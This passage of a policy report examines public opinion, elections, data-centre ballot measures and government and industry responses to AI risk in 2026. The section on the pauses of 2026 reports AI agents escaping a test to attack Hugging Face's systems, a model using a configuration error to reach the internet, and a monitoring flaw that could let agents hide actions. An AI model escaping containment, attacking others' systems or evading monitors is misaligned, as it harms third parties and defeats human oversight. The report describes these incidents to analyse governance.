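| AP-NORC, October | Should new laws regulating AI be a high priority for Congress? | About 40% |
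| Pew, October | How important is AI to your vote? | 44% very important |

AI came 11th of 16 issues in Pew's list, even though people could choose as many as they liked, and the economy came first with 84 per cent. A September poll of 1,502 registered voters put AI last of 13 issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI safety and had no reason to make the issue look unimportant. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) describes Gallup's October poll, in which the leading issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the single most important issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which left about 3 in 10 for everything else.

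Democrats and Republicans also differed more about how much AI mattered than about whether to regulate it. In Pew's poll, 54 per cent of supporters of Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 per cent of supporters of Republicans. That 20-point gap is larger than the 13-point gap Navigator found in support for more regulation. A Republican senator who opposes AI rules would disagree with most of his voters but might lose few of their votes.

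CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that the issue did help Democrats. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed local data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 to 25 per cent, and the link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centres because the candidates they already liked had done so.

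CBS News (2026) attributes the Democrats' victory mainly to the economy and disapproval of President Trump. Governors Greg Abbott, a Texas Republican, and Josh Shapiro, a Pennsylvania Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

### Votes on data centres

Voters were much less divided on measures about data centres themselves. On 3 November, the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for certain projects. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count published the day after the election, in which the side favouring greater limits had won 46 of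 the 47 measures decided so far that year.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the successful measures as bans or halts to construction, but many were milder. According to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), several apply only to facilities above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts (roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes), or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Others give residents more say over large projects. The measures range in severity from licensing to a pause to a ban.

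The margins were large. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of voters in Trenton approved a ban on facilities over 25 megawatts and 87 per cent in Perry approved restrictions. Mother Jones reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected data-centre development across all the measures. These towns were not a random sample, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people organise where they are already angry. But 76 per cent of voters in NBC's national exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, so the towns were probably not very unusual.

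The votes are better evidence of what people are willing to give up than most polls about AI, because they had real consequences. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce cites a study that estimates past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030, and it warns that towns with restrictions will lose jobs and tax revenue. Many voters seem to have known about the revenue. In CBS polling earlier in the year, more people thought data centres would help local tax revenue than thought they would hurt it.

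The votes also count against the idea that support disappears once an organised opponent appears. The campaign group Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, and at least one measure, in Monterey Park, had no formal opposition. Still, if companies spent anything like that much, they gained very little from it.

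However, these voters did not have to give up AI, because a town that bans data centres can still use chatbots that run in another state. When Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centres also power satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more. The votes therefore show that people will forgo local investment to avoid local drawbacks. Nobody voted on whether to make the different kind of sacrifice that Joan faces, which is accepting a year's delay to her software for a safety test.

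### Money from both sides

Two American political funding networks, both financed by people in the technology industry, tried to influence the congressional races. Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name) wants stricter regulation and has backing from the AI company Anthropic. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state laws, and its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

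According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two of its races still undecided when the report appeared. The spending totals are uncertain. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker according to which all such groups together spent only $79 million on House and Senate seats.

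Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First, is weak evidence of public opinion, because many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats and would have won without its money. In South Carolina's competitive Senate race, it spent more than $4 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

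Public First lost the most expensive race. It spent about $15 million supporting Bores in a June Democratic primary in New York, while Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores had co-written New York's AI law. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat wasn't a vote for weaker rules.

The advertisements are more informative than the win rates. Both networks exist to influence AI policy, but *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. Their strategists apparently thought other issues would win more votes, which is consistent with Cygnal's 1 per cent.

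Some candidates campaigned on AI. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who sponsored major AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns and also won. An issue that few voters put first can still help a candidate when hardly anyone is on the other side. Pew found that 61 per cent of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, while only 8 per cent liked such leaders.

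### Present costs or future danger

What people said about data centres suggests that most were thinking about their own surroundings. In the August survey reported by Talking Points Memo, people explained their opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment, including water supplies | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
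| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Utility bills ranked lower among people's reasons than news coverage of the election would suggest. One of the 13 per cent who cited distrust of AI wanted it "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle. Distrust may also have influenced people who gave other reasons, since CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed having a data centre nearby. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town council can refuse, so people may have opposed data centres as a way to object to AI in general.

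The elections thus support the view that people act once harm is visible, even if it has not yet reached them. Many of these towns had no large data centre, but their voters had heard about noise and electricity bills elsewhere and set limits before anyone built one nearby. Californians similarly paid for flood control after seeing New Orleans flood.

None of these measures requires anyone to test an AI system or to stop an agent from leaving its test environment. As with complaints about dust from early motor cars, the remedy addresses the nuisance people noticed, and other dangers need other rules. Limits on data centres could slow frontier AI if enough places adopted them, but developers can build elsewhere. In Ohio, where companies had more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, most of those that already had permits will go ahead.

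## Have officials and company leaders accepted early oversight of AI?

Voters in Ohio could keep a data centre out of their town, but only governments and AI companies can decide whether anyone tests a new system or halts its training. Many leaders in both groups have endorsed early oversight of AI since 2023, but fewer have kept to it when it might slow them down.

### Letters and pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures, including those of the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

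Two months after the letter, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of the three had signed the letter, which would have delayed their products by six months. The statement required no action from them, so signing it showed support but not a willingness to sacrifice anything.

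Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, which could have been expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the argument from rivalry applied to companies. But a promise to pause only when ahead offers no protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

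### The pauses of 2026

Five months later OpenAI did pause some of its work. In July 2026 its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules.

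OpenAI wrote that its precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It began monitoring far more of its internal work, which it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the activity.

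In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents attack its new defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

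Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. At the end of August, the company announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are the best evidence so far that company leaders will give something up before the public has suffered visible harm. But they were short, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop, because agents that attack strangers' computers can lead to lawsuits and investigations. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who paused before any accident, OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their systems had attacked real organisations.

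### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then asked for a lasting slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's capabilities should grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which could make progress much faster, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents might do. In *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express reports his warning that within six to twelve months more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

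He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its safety rules during training as well as before release.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

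Anthropic committed only to the first step, the least burdensome. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, also in Outlook India, points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

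Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain from a rule that keeps competitors in their current positions, but it may also lose a great deal, because investors are paying for fast growth. Walster's criminal was persuasive because listeners could see that he was arguing against his own interest, but it is hard to tell whether Amodei is doing the same.

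A request for binding law is better evidence of acceptance than a request for voluntary restraint, and Amodei had asked for binding law before the incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he complained that politics moves too slowly for AI and argued that governments should be able to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system. The July attack therefore seems to have changed his mind about speed more than about regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to meet them.

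### Officials and researchers before the incidents

American local officials had become more supportive of AI regulation three years earlier. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
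|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

No AI disaster happened that year. The release of a surprising product, and the publicity around it, may have been enough to change many minds, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. About half of the officials said they knew too little to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any within the next few years. Supporting regulation in general is easier than voting for a particular bill that a local employer opposes.

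Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so some of those who saw a serious danger apparently did not want progress to slow.

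### What the states did

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration described such rules as barriers to American leadership.

That July the Senate considered a provision that would have withheld some federal broadband money from states that enforced their own AI laws during the next ten years. Senators removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote was a defeat for the AI industry, but it placed no duty on any company. A senator who disliked AI regulation could still object to overriding state laws when Congress had nothing to replace them with. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the provision, was mainly concerned with protecting children and musicians.

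In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models costing more than $100 million to train, and a way to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Newsom said the bill regulated models by their size, regardless of whether people were using them for anything risky. A year later he signed a milder law from the same sponsor. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

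Both laws came before the incidents of 2026, so state officials accepted some oversight because of warnings. But they accepted mostly disclosure, the mildest measure, and California rejected mandatory testing. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) lists Illinois, Colorado and Texas among the other states whose laws AI companies must follow.

### The president and the accord

In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also rejected Amodei's slowdown, explaining that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Three days after the November elections he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it would bring (Hindustan Times, *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*).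 Later that month he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Hindustan Times, *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*).

He did accept voluntary oversight in September 2026, when he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes its internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight, none of which is legally binding. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December that each would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

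The companies will choose and pay these auditors. As with the Bureau of Mines' tests of leaded petrol, the value of the audits will depend on whether the auditors can publish findings the companies dislike.

### Congress after the elections

Democrats, who want binding rules for AI, won control of Congress in the elections. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals, which include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the request does not have the force of law.

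Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 and 67 votes if everyone votes), which would require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to make light rules more likely, and he supports such rules.

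Some Republicans in Congress are interested in AI oversight. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September. Cruz had championed the provision against state AI laws a year earlier. The report's anonymous sources said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control. If they are right, Coxon's warning and resignation influenced these senators more than the cyberattacks did. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

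Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. Representative Lori Trahan may go ahead with a stricter version of her frontier AI bill without its Republican co-author, which would please supporters of strong rules but make a veto harder to override.

A bill on energy costs has moved quickly. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill, which would change federal permits for energy projects and protect households from the cost of supplying data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators, like voters, seem to find it easier to act on electricity costs than on how AI systems behave.

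### Europe's law and its delay

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the European Parliament approved it in 2024, though no large AI disaster had happened. The act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts duties on companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring or policing. Researchers had already documented some of the harms, such as biased hiring software, but the rules on the most powerful general-purpose models rested largely on forecasts. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace binding rules on such models with voluntary codes, partly to protect European developers.

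European leaders became less willing to accept early oversight of AI as the deadlines approached. The main duties for high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, more than forty European companies asked for a two-year delay. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the duties because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. A law that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys.

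The EU kept its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test these models, demand information from their developers, order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

The delay helped thousands of European businesses, while the powers that took effect mostly burden a handful of American companies. European governments may have found it easier to accept a rule when the burden would fall mostly on others. The choice also looks like a sensible way to put the largest dangers first. The code of practice for these models had come out in July 2025, about two months late but before their developers' duties began to apply.

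### Rivalry, lobbying, incidents and public opinion

Leaders who refuse limits most often cite fear of rivals. Amodei, who shares some of that fear, says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips. The Chinese newspaper Global Times replied that his plan was an attempt to hold China back.

Trump's chip policy makes rivalry with China a less convincing explanation of his position. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. A government that mainly feared losing the race would probably not sell its rival the equipment, although one could argue that such sales keep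 China dependent on American technology. Lobbying and the prospect of profit seem to matter at least as much as rivalry.

The incidents explain the companies' behaviour better than that of officials. OpenAI built ever more powerful models through years of forecasts of harm, but stopped some of its work immediately after the Hugging Face attack. The president saw the same attacks and did not change his position. This may be because OpenAI's staff had to investigate and repair the failure themselves, whereas an official could treat it as a technical problem at someone else's company.

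Public opinion has mostly made it safer for politicians who already favour measures such as testing to support them, because most voters agree. It did not stop Washington from removing regulation in 2025, although majorities already wanted AI regulated, and Trump has kept refusing strict rules since his party lost Congress. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that public interest and new state laws had made her more hopeful about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

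### When a state would prefer to pause

Rivalry would matter less if both sides had a selfish reason to stop. Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to find when two rival states would each prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state chooses either to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, which harms both states by an amount *C*. A state that pauses may still win, and its system is then certain to be safe.

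If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

*C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − p ÷ q) − 1*

In this formula, *r* is the risk from racing, here 0.15. *W* is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything. The state's chance of winning is *p* if both pause and *q* if it races alone.

Suppose the two rival states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.5. If one races alone, its chance rises to about 82 per cent under one of the paper's settings, and its expected value is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad losing control would be relative to how good victory would be. This falls below 0.5 when *C* is more than about 1.6, and neither state then gains by breaking a joint pause. If the other state is already racing, the threshold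 is much higher, at about 8.9.

| Cost of losing control, where a safe victory is worth 1 | Best choice for two equal rivals |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the other pauses, race if the other races |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

In the middle range the problem is trust, so inspections could determine whether the states race or pause. If one state has a large lead, with a 90 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it would join a mutual pause however small *C* was, but the weaker state would join only if *C* was at least 3.7. Tighter chip controls could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

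The model's weakest assumption is that pausing removes all the danger. If a pause slows progress just as much but only reduces the risk from 15 to 10 per cent, the threshold for two equal rivals to keep a joint pause rises from 1.6 to about 6. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor, although Roussel and colleagues accept that a governing party may care more about the next election than the country's long-term interests.

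One preprint argues that a moratorium is becoming more likely because leaders increasingly see loss of control as costly. Its evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, and includes the Biden order that Trump later revoked. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that states act on the cost their leaders perceive. A president who thinks AI is almost completely good has little reason to pause, even if the true cost is far above the threshold for doing so.
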